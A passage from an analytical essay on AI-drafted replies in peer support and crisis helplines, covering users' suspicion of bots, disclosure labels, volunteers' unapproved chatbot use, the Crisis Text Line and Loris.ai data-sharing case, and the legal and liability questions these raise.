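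Suppose a fifth of the replies on a forum start as AI drafts and readers can't tell which ones. Readers then doubt all replies equally, so four fifths of the replies they doubt were written entirely by volunteers. Volunteers can't avoid this doubt by refusing to use the tool. This is why Kim and colleagues argue that communities should decide together whether to allow AI, and that one member's willingness to use it is not enough.

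Spillover is so far a prediction. The study did not measure anyone's trust in other people's comments, and the participants were mostly imagining how readers would react. The sample probably also understates the opposition, because the participants were willing to try an AI tool, while several forums refused to let the researchers recruit and some members criticised the whole idea.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest experimental evidence. In its nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received replies written by a language model. Among those told that a person was the author, participants who suspected that AI had helped found the replies less empathic and supportive, although nobody had suggested to them that AI was involved. Spillover would produce this pattern,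 but the researchers did not control who became suspicious, and a reply that seemed unempathic could itself have caused the suspicion.

Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warns in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that sincerity may begin to disappear as people come to assume that AI writes every message. A direct test would be to show readers the same human-written replies on two versions of a forum, only one of which advertised a writing tool.

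### "Are you a bot?"

In *Are you an AI?*, Shah and colleagues studied what support seekers say when they suspect their counsellor is an AI. They used a language model to search their 75,777 Vandrevala chats from 31 May 2024 to 31 March 2025, which they say involved no AI help. Support seekers asked whether the counsellor was an AI in 1,157 chats (1.5%), and the monthly rate rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

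The true share of people with doubts must be higher, because the search counted only those who voiced them. It also excluded ambiguous questions such as "Are you real?" unless the context made the meaning clear.

The rise fits with growing familiarity with chatbots. One support seeker was tired of AI apps after a year of using them, and another wrote, "I have chatgpt and meta to get comforting words". However, the copilot arrived about three weeks before the data end, and the researchers do not explain how they kept copilot chats out of the sample. If some were included, a few of the suspicions in March, the last month, may have been correct. The researchers also acknowledge that counsellors could have used AI secretly, against the helpline's policy, though they expect this to be rare.

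Of the 1,157 people who raised the question, 250 (21.5%) said they wanted a human and two said they wanted an AI. Most expressed no clear preference. These people had contacted a human helpline, so it is unsurprising that far more of them wanted a human than an AI. Some also behaved differently because they believed they were talking to a machine. One person apologised for "being rude" after learning that the counsellor was human.

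Suspicion came up in about 2.7% of chats involving suicidal thoughts and 1.3% of the others, calculated from the published counts. Part of the gap may reflect chat length, since people have more time to become suspicious in a longer chat.

More than two thirds of the suspicions came in the first half of the conversation. Some early ones may have been about the helpline's automated welcome messages. The suspicion had no clear trigger in 601 chats. In the others, the triggers the language model identified most often were questions the counsellor had not answered (231 chats), repetitive replies (188), impersonal replies (161) and long delays (110).

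These behaviours could plausibly make a person sound like a bot, and overworked counsellors show all of them. But the evidence that they cause suspicion is weak. Human coders often disagreed about the triggers (their F1 score was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers did not check how often counsellors did the same things in chats where nobody became suspicious. A copilot could reduce or increase suspicion, because it might shorten delays but add the repetition that counsellors complain about.

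### Reassurance and avoidance

In 975 of the chats, the counsellor reassured the support seeker, typically by saying they were a real person. In the other 182, the counsellor avoided the question and steered the chat back to the support seeker's problem. The table shows what happened next.

| What the support seeker did | After reassurance | After avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Became less suspicious | 54.8% | 0% |
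| Moved on | 27.6% | 47.8% |
| Kept pressing | 13.2% | 16.5% |
| Ended the conversation | 3.4% | 31.3% |
| Became hostile | 1.0% | 4.4% |

The difference in how many people left is striking, but the data are observational, and the two groups of chats differed. The language model had marked unanswered questions as the trigger in 133 of the 182 chats where the counsellor avoided the question, compared with 76 of the 975 where the counsellor gave reassurance. Many of the counsellors who avoided the question may therefore have already been handling the chat badly, perhaps because they were busy with other chats. The unanswered question may also have been "Are you a bot?" itself, in which case the model counted one lapse twice.

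Human coders agreed only moderately about how support seekers had reacted (kappa 0.47), and the study did not measure whether anyone felt better by the end. Even so, counsellors have little reason to avoid the question when someone asks whether a human is there, because a person who gets no answer has good reason to suspect that there isn't.

If the sample is what the researchers say it is, these counsellors could easily reassure people because the reassurance was true. One wrote, "I assure you; this is not ai!" A counsellor who has been sending drafts from a copilot can't say that without qualification. They could still truthfully say "I am a real person", but many people are asking a broader question. The person who already had ChatGPT for comforting words, for example, wanted to know where the words came from.

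If a support seeker asks about AI, an honest answer might be, "I'm a person and I'm reading what you write. A program sometimes suggests wording, and I decide what to send." No study has tested whether that reassures anyone. The counsellor could also offer to write the rest of the chat without AI suggestions. Most of the Vandrevala counsellors interviewed had already cut back on the copilot after a support seeker asked about AI, so the offer would mean telling the support seeker about it openly. But counsellors would then lose the drafts in some of the hardest chats, where suspicion is more common.

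### What a label costs

Researchers have shown people identical messages with different labels to measure the effect of believing that AI was involved. The experiment closest to a copilot is about medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people in two studies the same answers to patients' questions, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or an AI together with a doctor.

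In the first study, people rated the answers less empathic when the label named an AI (d = 0.27) or an AI with a doctor (d = 0.26) than when it named only a doctor. These effects are small, and a reader who saw the doctor label would give a higher rating than a reader who saw one of the AI labels about 57% of the time. The second study found a similar pattern, and people were also less willing to follow advice that involved AI (d of at least 0.31).

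The doctor's involvement brought no measurable benefit, which is discouraging for services that hope "a human checks everything" will settle people's doubts. But in the second study the combined label described an AI chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised, rather than a person who wrote a message and accepted one suggested edit. The questions were also a stranger's, about matters such as reflux or a colonoscopy, where warmth matters less than it does to someone who feels alone.

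In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) studied how people rate advice for a friend facing a break-up. People wrote half of the 100 texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half. The researchers randomly labelled the texts as human-written or AI-written, regardless of who wrote them. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect. In the second, with 500, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an emoji. Advice labelled as AI-written then scored lower for overall quality (d = 0.26) and for emotional empathy, the sense that the author shares the reader's feelings (d = 0.21).

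The abstract describes the evidence for a bias against AI as limited, which understates the results of the second experiment. Its effects are about as large as those in the medical studies, and the ratings in the first experiment leaned the same way. The second experiment's label was more prominent, which may explain its stronger result. In the first experiment, 288 of 931 people could not correctly recall what they had been told about authorship, and the researchers excluded them. A discreet label on a support platform could do little harm to ratings because many people would miss or forget it, but then it would also do little to inform them.

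The wording of the messages mattered more than the label. GPT-4's messages scored 0.41 standard deviations higher for quality than the human ones in the first experiment and 0.53 higher in the second. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, describes the same two opposing effects across the field. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite its pooled estimate of 0.54 for the advantage of AI wording in empathy ratings.

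A service that labels its messages honestly needs to know how AI text labelled as AI compares with human text labelled as human. Festor and colleagues did not test this separately, but the averages from their first experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5, allow a rough comparison.

| Rating | AI text, labelled AI | Human text, labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.91 | 3.64 |
| Detects the person's feelings | 3.98 | 3.58 |
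| Seems to share similar feelings or situations | 3.23 | 3.46 |
| Wants to engage with empathy | 4.13 | 3.96 |

Text correctly labelled as AI-written scored higher on three of the four ratings, but lower on the one closest to the purpose of peer support, which is to offer help from someone who has had similar experiences.

The advantage of AI wording also depends on who writes the human replies. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants knew who had written each reply. They rated AI replies about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale when undergraduate assistants had written the human replies. The gap shrank to about 0.2 points when the human replies were ones that earlier researchers had selected for quality, some of them written by crisis responders. For well-trained volunteers, an AI label could therefore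 cancel out much of the benefit of better wording. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports results more favourable to AI. Its 556 participants preferred AI replies even to those of crisis responders, and also when they knew who had written each reply, but they were judging replies to other people's experiences.

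Recipients' own reactions are more relevant, and they also value a message less when it is labelled as AI-written. Rubin and colleagues found that people with real emotional situations rated AI-labelled replies as less empathic and felt worse after reading them. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) reports that AI messages made recipients feel more heard than human messages did, but that recipients felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the message.

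### Why the same words mean less

Readers normally infer something about the sender from a kind message. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested this with imagined apologies and accusations, some with an AI label. People treated labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) offers a related explanation, that empathy leads people to expect closeness and future commitment but stops doing so when it takes little effort or is outsourced.

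If that is right, a label should reduce trust more on 7 Cups, where people return to the same volunteer, than on Koko, where two strangers exchange one short note. Nobody seems to have compared the two.

Perceived effort is also part of the explanation. A forum moderator in the PeerPen study supported building the tool into Reddit but feared that a suicidal person would take an AI reply to mean "you can't even be bothered to sit down and write". Yet Wenger and colleagues' participants thought that the AI had put *more* effort into its replies than the human writers had. They had chosen AI for those replies and knew the replies came from it, whereas someone who expects a volunteer's own words may see the same text as a shortcut.

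### Should services tell people?

The argument against disclosure is that it makes a helpful message less helpful. The label experiments partly support this, but they measured ratings, mostly by people who were not in distress. None of them shows whether a label makes someone in crisis leave the chat or stop asking for help.

Concealing the AI could even produce better average ratings than labelling it. Suppose that a label lowers every reader's rating by 0.25 standard deviations, and that without one only 2.6% of readers discover the AI, the same share that voiced suspicion at Vandrevala in March 2025. Concealment would then produce the worse average only if discovery lowered each of those readers' ratings by more than about 38 times as much as the label would have.

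This calculation leaves out people who suspect AI but never ask, and any damage to trust in other volunteers. It also counts the harm of discovery only as hurt feelings, whereas the moderator worried about pushing a suicidal person further into despair. No experiment has measured that risk, and it would be hard to do so ethically. Above all, the benefit of concealment depends on support seekers believing something false about a matter many of them care about.

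The better argument for disclosure is therefore that people are entitled to know when AI helped write a message. The assistant makes replying easier for the volunteer, but the support seeker, who had no say in its use, may get less human attention. A service that expects people would object to this has a reason to tell them, even if ratings drop.

A second argument for labels is that they could protect volunteers who write their own replies from suspicion. If every AI-assisted reply had a label, a reply without one would be evidence that a person had written it alone. But this works only if the labels are reliable, and a volunteer can paste a post into ChatGPT and copy the answer back unlabelled. Labels also remind readers that the tool exists, which could make people suspicious in a community where few had thought about AI.

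### More than one kind of label

A single "AI-assisted" label doesn't distinguish a volunteer who accepted one phrase from one who sent a whole draft unread. Kim and colleagues suggest recording whether a reply was generated, revised or only lightly assisted, and letting each community decide what to display. Their interviews suggest that recording whether the volunteer or the AI wrote first would also be useful.

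Such detail might reduce the loss of trust caused by disclosure. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study with 261 participants, found that disclosure made writers seem less trustworthy and caring, especially in social and emotional messages, but that the effect depended on how visible the human effort was. Reis and colleagues also cite a study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when assured that humans would make the decisions. A label such as "Written by a volunteer, who used a program to check the wording" might therefore earn more trust than the combined label did in the medical experiments. However, it would be untrue for most replies that begin as an AI draft, so platforms couldn't use it for those.

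Kim and colleagues also propose a setting that lets support seekers refuse AI-assisted replies. Many people would use it. When Wenger and colleagues repeatedly offered participants a choice between human and AI empathy, those in the first three studies chose the human 57% to 62% of the time. Each participant made 16 or 20 choices, so some may have tried both out of curiosity, which would make the preference for humans look weaker than it is.

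This kind of setting suits a forum, where a post can wait for a volunteer who writes unaided. On a crisis line, sorting people by preference could lengthen the queue for those who want a counsellor who writes without AI. The helpline could instead mention the copilot before the first message, whereas Koko's label arrived with the reply. Anyone could then ask their counsellor to switch the copilot off, and would keep the same counsellor without having to wait.

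## Unapproved chatbots, crisis data and the rules

Helpline volunteers may use AI to write replies even if the helpline gives them no tool for it. Some Crisis Text Line volunteers told Neville in interviews that they used ChatGPT on their own initiative. Some used it to proofread, and others to look up mental health topics or ways to respond to a particular kind of crisis. One copied excerpts of real conversations into it and asked for suggestions. Neville doesn't report how many volunteers took part or how many used ChatGPT, so the interviews don't show how common this is.

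### What leaves the chat and what comes back

A volunteer who asks ChatGPT a general question about panic attacks discloses nothing about anyone. Asking it to proofread a reply can disclose something, because replies often repeat what the other person has said. Someone who checks the spelling of "I'm so sorry your stepfather locked you out again" has passed on part of a confidential chat. Pasting in whole excerpts passes on far more, and Neville warns that the company may use the text to train its models or lose it in a data breach. Removing the name may not help if the story is unusual enough to identify the person.

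Samaritans' *Using AI for emotional support* advises the public not to give chatbots personal information they wouldn't want stored. Support seekers can't follow that advice when a volunteer pastes their information into a chatbot without telling them.

Volunteers who use ChatGPT also bypass guidance that experts have checked. Crisis Text Line gives volunteers a menu of vetted resources and answers to common questions. One of Neville's interviewees instead asked ChatGPT questions such as "how to solve mental issues concerning loved ones", picked one or two points from the answer and added some ideas of their own. Every question this volunteer quoted asked for a solution, so ChatGPT would tend to offer some. This could lead to the early advice that professionals criticised in the Singapore study.

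Unapproved chatbot use also weakens supervision. danah boyd (2022), a founding board member of Crisis Text Line, writes in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that supervisors there review conversations both to help during the chat and to give feedback later. They can read the message a volunteer sent, but not the volunteer's prompt to ChatGPT or its answer. A supervisor might praise a volunteer for a reflection that ChatGPT wrote and never learn that the volunteer can't write one. The service also uses past conversations to improve its training, so chatbot text could become an example for new volunteers.

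### A ban or an approved tool

Crisis Text Line's *Code of Conduct* (2026) now bans third-party AI "for any purpose" connected with a conversation, including drafting replies and asking about the service's own protocols. Volunteers who break the privacy rules risk dismissal. It is unclear when the service added the ban, so Neville's interviewees may not have been breaking a written rule. The wording could also cover volunteers who mean no harm, since many browsers and phone keyboards now have built-in AI writing aids.

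The main argument for an approved tool is that volunteers who don't know what to say will still look for help under a ban, and the service can't see what they do on a second device. With an approved tool, the service can choose the supplier, remove identifying details before the model receives the text and keep a record of each draft.

Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* shows that such safeguards are possible. It describes software that summarises conversations for helplines' records. Helplines had to opt in, the developers removed identifying details before any experiments, and OpenAI agreed not to retain the text. Counsellors rated about 60% of the summaries and gave 81% of those the top rating, very accurate, which amounts to roughly half of all summaries. However, the software doesn't write to support seekers, and helplines, not the people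 whose conversations it summarised, chose to opt in.

An approved tool could also do more harm overall than a ban, even if each draft is safer, because many more volunteers would use it. Suppose that under a ban, volunteers use ChatGPT in 50 of every 1,000 chats, and it makes a dangerous suggestion in one of every 100 chats where they use it. An approved tool makes a dangerous suggestion in only one of every 500, but volunteers use it in 600 of every 1,000 chats and ChatGPT in another ten. Per 1,000 chats, there would be 0.5 dangerous suggestions under the ban and 1.3 with the approved tool. In this invented example, the approved tool protects confidentiality better, because volunteers use ChatGPT in 40 fewer chats. The comparison leaves out any bad replies that the drafts would prevent, which nobody has measured.

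The privacy case for an approved tool is therefore strong, but the safety case is unproven. Services could first try the smaller step of making the vetted menu easier to search. Some of Neville's interviewees wanted information that the menu may already have contained, so better search would remove one reason to use ChatGPT without putting AI drafts into more chats.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

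Services can misuse confidential conversations too. In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had shared conversation data with Loris.ai, a for-profit company that Crisis Text Line's founder, Nancy Lublin, had started. According to Silicon Republic's summary of Politico's findings, the non-profit owned part of Loris, Loris had pledged to share some of its revenue with the non-profit, and the two had the same chief executive for at least a year and a half.

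Loris's product was itself a writing assistant. It helped customer service staff judge a customer's mood and compose effective replies, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. boyd recalls that the board had agreed to a different plan, which was to teach companies' staff the skills that crisis volunteers learn. She hoped this might reduce the need for a crisis line, while some other board members saw Loris as a possible source of income. The agreement gave Loris controlled access to data with personal details removed.

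In 2021, Loris advertised that its AI drew on an analysis of "nearly 200 million messages", which may overstate the data it received from the helpline Crisis Text Line. By early 2022, the helpline had held 6.7 million conversations, or roughly 200 million messages at a typical length of about 30 messages each. But Loris last accessed the data in early 2020, so it may have used the helpline's total in its marketing.

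Crisis Text Line automatically sent everyone who texted the service a link to its terms and treated continuing the conversation as consent. boyd, who studies technology and privacy, writes that she knew no one would read the terms and advised her colleagues to proceed on that assumption. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* raised the question of whether people would keep texting if a notice plainly told them that their conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer support tool.

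Crisis Text Line first defended the arrangement by stressing that the data was anonymous. EPIC (2022), a privacy organisation that had earlier praised the helpline's handling of data for academic research, replied that no amount of anonymisation could make commercial use acceptable. It also pointed out that the helpline had promised in 2016 never to allow such use. Volunteers had written about half of the messages without pay, and a former volunteer's petition, *Ask Crisis Text Line to stop monetizing conversations as data*, accused the helpline of taking advantage of their good will.

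The arrangement ended within days. On 31 January 2022, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had stopped sharing data and had asked Loris to delete what it held. It also promised to make its terms easier to understand. boyd wrote that she would not have voted for the arrangement had she known what she knew by then. In *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy…’”*, the helpline's chief executive, Trujillo (2025), stated that the helpline had cut all ties with Loris and made no financial gain. She disclosed that she had previously worked for one of Loris's investors.

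### What a model keeps

Neither the 2022 announcement nor Trujillo's letter mentions the models that Loris had trained. Deleting a transcript does not remove what a model has learned from it, so the company's product could keep benefiting from the conversations after the files were deleted. This also matters for several tools described earlier, since researchers trained CARE on 7 Cups chats and PeerPen on posts from a suicide forum. The Dutch helpline could remove an old chat from its tool's database, but the network that matches messages has also learned from the helpline's chats.

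boyd makes a good case that some reuse is right. She argues that it would have been unethical *not* to use past conversations to train volunteers better, even without explicit consent, because the people who text next deserve the best help available. Using chats to improve the same service's support is easier to defend than using them to sell software, since the benefit goes to people in a similar position and the helpline remains responsible for the result.

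A copilot from an outside supplier blurs that distinction. The supplier may use one helpline's chats to improve a product it then sells to an insurer or a retailer. A helpline can prevent this only by contract, and the contract has to cover the trained model as well as the data. It should also restrict changes of purpose. Loris, for example, first planned to teach empathy but ended up selling chat software.

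Crisis Text Line's current terms do not rule out another such partner. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), the service may share anonymised data with third parties "for any reason", keeps such data indefinitely and can't recall it once shared. The policy is clearer than before because the short summary at the top mentions this, but a person in crisis still has to read it. People can text DELETE to have their transcripts removed, but not any anonymised copies already shared.

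The helpline still finds outside uses for what it has learned. In August 2026, Crisis Text Line (2026) announced a partnership with Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which is developing standards for testing how AI products respond to young people at risk. This work is much closer to helping people in distress than customer service is. It is unclear whether the partnership involves sharing transcripts.

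### What the services allow

Services differ widely in the AI they use and in what they let volunteers do:

| Service | The service's own AI | Volunteers' use of outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line | Sorts the queue by urgency; supports training | Banned in connection with conversations |
| Trans Lifeline | May transcribe calls and redact transcripts | Not covered in its public terms |
| Exhale Pro-Voice | Board recommends against it | Board recommends against it |
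| Vandrevala Foundation | Copilot that drafts replies | Against its policy before the copilot; unclear now |
| 7 Cups | Filters that detect suicidal language | Unclear |

Trans Lifeline, a peer support line run by trans people, is well known for refusing AI. Its *Terms of Service and Privacy Policy* (2025) rules out programs that generate text, AI predictions of risk and the use of its data to train outside programs, but allows AI to turn recorded calls into transcripts and remove sensitive details from them. The distinction is sensible because neither permitted task affects what the support seeker hears. But the terms describe the organisation's own systems, and a volunteer could still consult ChatGPT on a phone.

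The *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* of Exhale Pro-Voice, which offers emotional support by text after an abortion, goes further and covers transcription and summaries as well as chatbots. One reason for the policy is the changing regulation of reproductive health information, which makes a leaked chat more dangerous for people who text Exhale than for most. However, the board only "strongly recommends" that volunteers avoid AI, so it is less clear what happens to a volunteer who uses it anyway.

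Crisis Text Line's position is roughly what boyd calls "augmentation not automation". At a board meeting, she opposed automating conversations, but she supports using AI to decide who gets an answer first when the queue is long. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reserves the term "imminent risk" for texters who plan to act within 24 hours. boyd admits that the first few messages are an imperfect and sometimes biased guide to who needs help most, so AI that only orders the queue can still harm someone by leaving them to wait.

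The main public concern about 7 Cups has been control over data. A 2023 update to the Mozilla Foundation's *7 Cups* (2022) found the platform's privacy policy clearer than before but still vague about whether all users had the same rights to see and delete their data. Even if users could delete all their data from 7 Cups, this would not delete text that a volunteer had pasted into a chatbot.

### Peer support under Illinois law

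In 2025, Illinois passed one of the first American laws on AI in therapy, *Public Act 104-0054*. The act allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, limits how they may use AI, and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It exempts peer support, but defines this as help given "without clinical intervention" by people with "lived experience" of mental health conditions or recovery from substance use.

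Many volunteers on 7 Cups or TalkLife would fit that definition. A psychology graduate on a crisis line might not, if they had never had a mental health condition. Conducting a suicide risk assessment might also count as clinical intervention. The act doesn't mention crisis lines, and it defines therapy broadly enough to include services that "improve" someone's mental health. Read literally, it could therefore forbid some volunteer crisis work even without AI. Legislators probably didn't intend that, but a service in Illinois would be unwise to assume that calling its volunteers "peers" exempts them.

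Oddly, the exemption also leaves volunteers freer to use AI than licensed professionals. Professionals may use it for paperwork and some background tasks, but not for "therapeutic communication", which includes offering reassurance or empathy. On a plain reading, a psychologist who edits an AI draft of a comforting message is outside the permitted uses even if they check every word, while an exempt volunteer with an hour of training can send the same draft unread. The act also bars professionals from letting AI detect emotions, which would rule out the kind of emotion display that the Singapore researchers tested if it read a real client's messages.

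Its definition of consent could be useful more widely. Professionals need a client's written consent before using AI for background tasks when a session is recorded or transcribed, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. Neither Crisis Text Line's automatic link nor the Vandrevala Foundation's privacy policy would meet that standard. (The standard doesn't apply to exempt peer support.)

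### When a human presses send

Most chatbot laws regulate programs that talk to people directly. According to NASW-Illinois, the state's association of social workers, the Illinois regulator now has authority over chatbots that offer advice or emotional support. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to tell users they are talking to AI if they could reasonably think otherwise. A person who writes to a volunteer is talking to a human, so laws of this kind don't appear to cover replies that AI drafts for the volunteer.

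California's AB 3030 requires clinics and similar health care providers to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed them. Peer support services are generally not clinics, so the law probably doesn't apply to them. Even if it did, review by most volunteers would not remove the need for a label, because they would not be licensed or certified.

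The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Its transparency rules require developers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. The rule on labelling AI-written text covers text published to inform the public, not private messages. Companies that make text generators must also mark their output in a form that machines can detect, but the person reading the chat would not recognise such a mark.

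European data protection law is more demanding. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health information special protection, so an organisation needs a specific legal ground to use it, such as explicit consent. The organisation must also tell people what it uses their data for and who receives it, and have a contract with any supplier that processes the data on its behalf. A European helpline could therefore have to mention its copilot's supplier in a privacy notice even if no rule required it to label the messages.

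A volunteer who pasted an identifiable chat into a private ChatGPT account would probably cause a data breach. The helpline would have 72 hours after learning of it to notify the regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put the person's rights at risk. A rule that makes volunteers afraid to admit a mistake could keep the helpline from learning of the breach and reporting it.

### One harmful message

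Suppose a 19-year-old man writes, "I've got everything I need in my room. I just want it to be over by tomorrow." His message hints at both the means and the timing of a suicide attempt. The service's copilot drafts a reply that asks about neither: "That sounds exhausting. Things often look different after some sleep. Would you like to try a breathing exercise?" The volunteer has three chats open and sends the draft after nine seconds. The young man says thanks and leaves, and by morning he is in hospital after a suicide attempt.

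The volunteer sent the message, and may have signed a contract that puts much of the risk on them. Crisis Text Line's *Volunteer Terms of Service & Privacy Policy* (2026) makes volunteers assume all risk of using its platform and indemnify the organisation (cover its losses) if they provide the service improperly or break the terms. Crisis Text Line has no copilot of this kind, but a service that does could have similar terms. It could then argue that the volunteer acted improperly by sending the draft without asking about safety, even though they had used the tool as intended.

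In the United States, the federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally shields volunteers for non-profits from claims over ordinary carelessness in their role, but not over gross negligence. It also doesn't prevent the organisation from suing its own volunteer, so it may be little help against an indemnity clause. A volunteer who broke the rules by taking a reply from ChatGPT would be in a weaker position, because the service could argue that this was outside the role.

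The service made most of the decisions that led to the message. It chose the copilot, allowed three chats at once, trained the volunteer and decided whether a warning would appear before the draft. It therefore bears the largest share of moral responsibility, regardless of its terms. Its lawyers might rely on a release like the one in Trans Lifeline's terms, in which callers give up claims against the line and its volunteers, including claims for negligence, injury and death. Courts do not always enforce such releases, and people in crisis are poorly placed to agree to one.

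The supplier would probably answer that a person was supposed to check every draft. That answer would be more convincing if the volunteer had used a general chatbot without permission. A company that sells a copilot to crisis lines knows that its users are busy and should test whether the model detects a message like this one. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier had been careless.

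Causation is hard to prove against any of them. The young man would have to show that a better reply would probably have changed what happened that night. The volunteers Sim and Choo interviewed mostly held themselves accountable when something went wrong, so a volunteer might well accept the blame before anyone examined the copilot.

### What the records would show

A transcript alone would make the volunteer look like the sole author of the message. An investigator would need several other records to see what had happened:

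| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the words? | The draft and the message as sent |
| Could the volunteer have read the draft properly? | The time between draft and sending, and the number of open chats |
| What did the copilot have to work with? | The messages and instructions that the model received |
| Did anyone know about the fault? | The model version, test results and earlier complaints |
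| Could the volunteer have got help? | Risk alerts, requests for a supervisor and the replies |

If a volunteer used an unapproved chatbot, the first three would be at least partly missing from the service's files. The prompt and the answer would be in the volunteer's own account, where the volunteer could delete them.

Keeping records long enough to investigate complaints conflicts with protecting people's privacy. Trans Lifeline deletes recordings and text logs after 90 days, which protects callers but could remove the evidence before a family thinks to complain. Crisis Text Line keeps identifiable data for up to seven years. OpenAI agreed to retain no data for Tech Matters. A supplier with that arrangement can't reconstruct a draft afterwards, so the service has to keep its own copy. Drafts contain the same private details as the chat and need the same protection. A reasonable compromise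 would be to store them for a short fixed period and suspend deletion when someone reports harm.

Reports of near misses are just as important, because most bad drafts will not lead to a hospital admission or a lawsuit. A volunteer who deletes a dangerous suggestion prevents harm in one chat, but the same model may produce it for someone else an hour later. A button for reporting drafts would let the service warn its supplier and look for similar cases. Volunteers should also be able to report drafts they sent and later regretted, but an indemnity clause gives them a reason not to, because the report could become evidence in a claim against them. The service could remove that fear by promising in writing not to use such reports against them.
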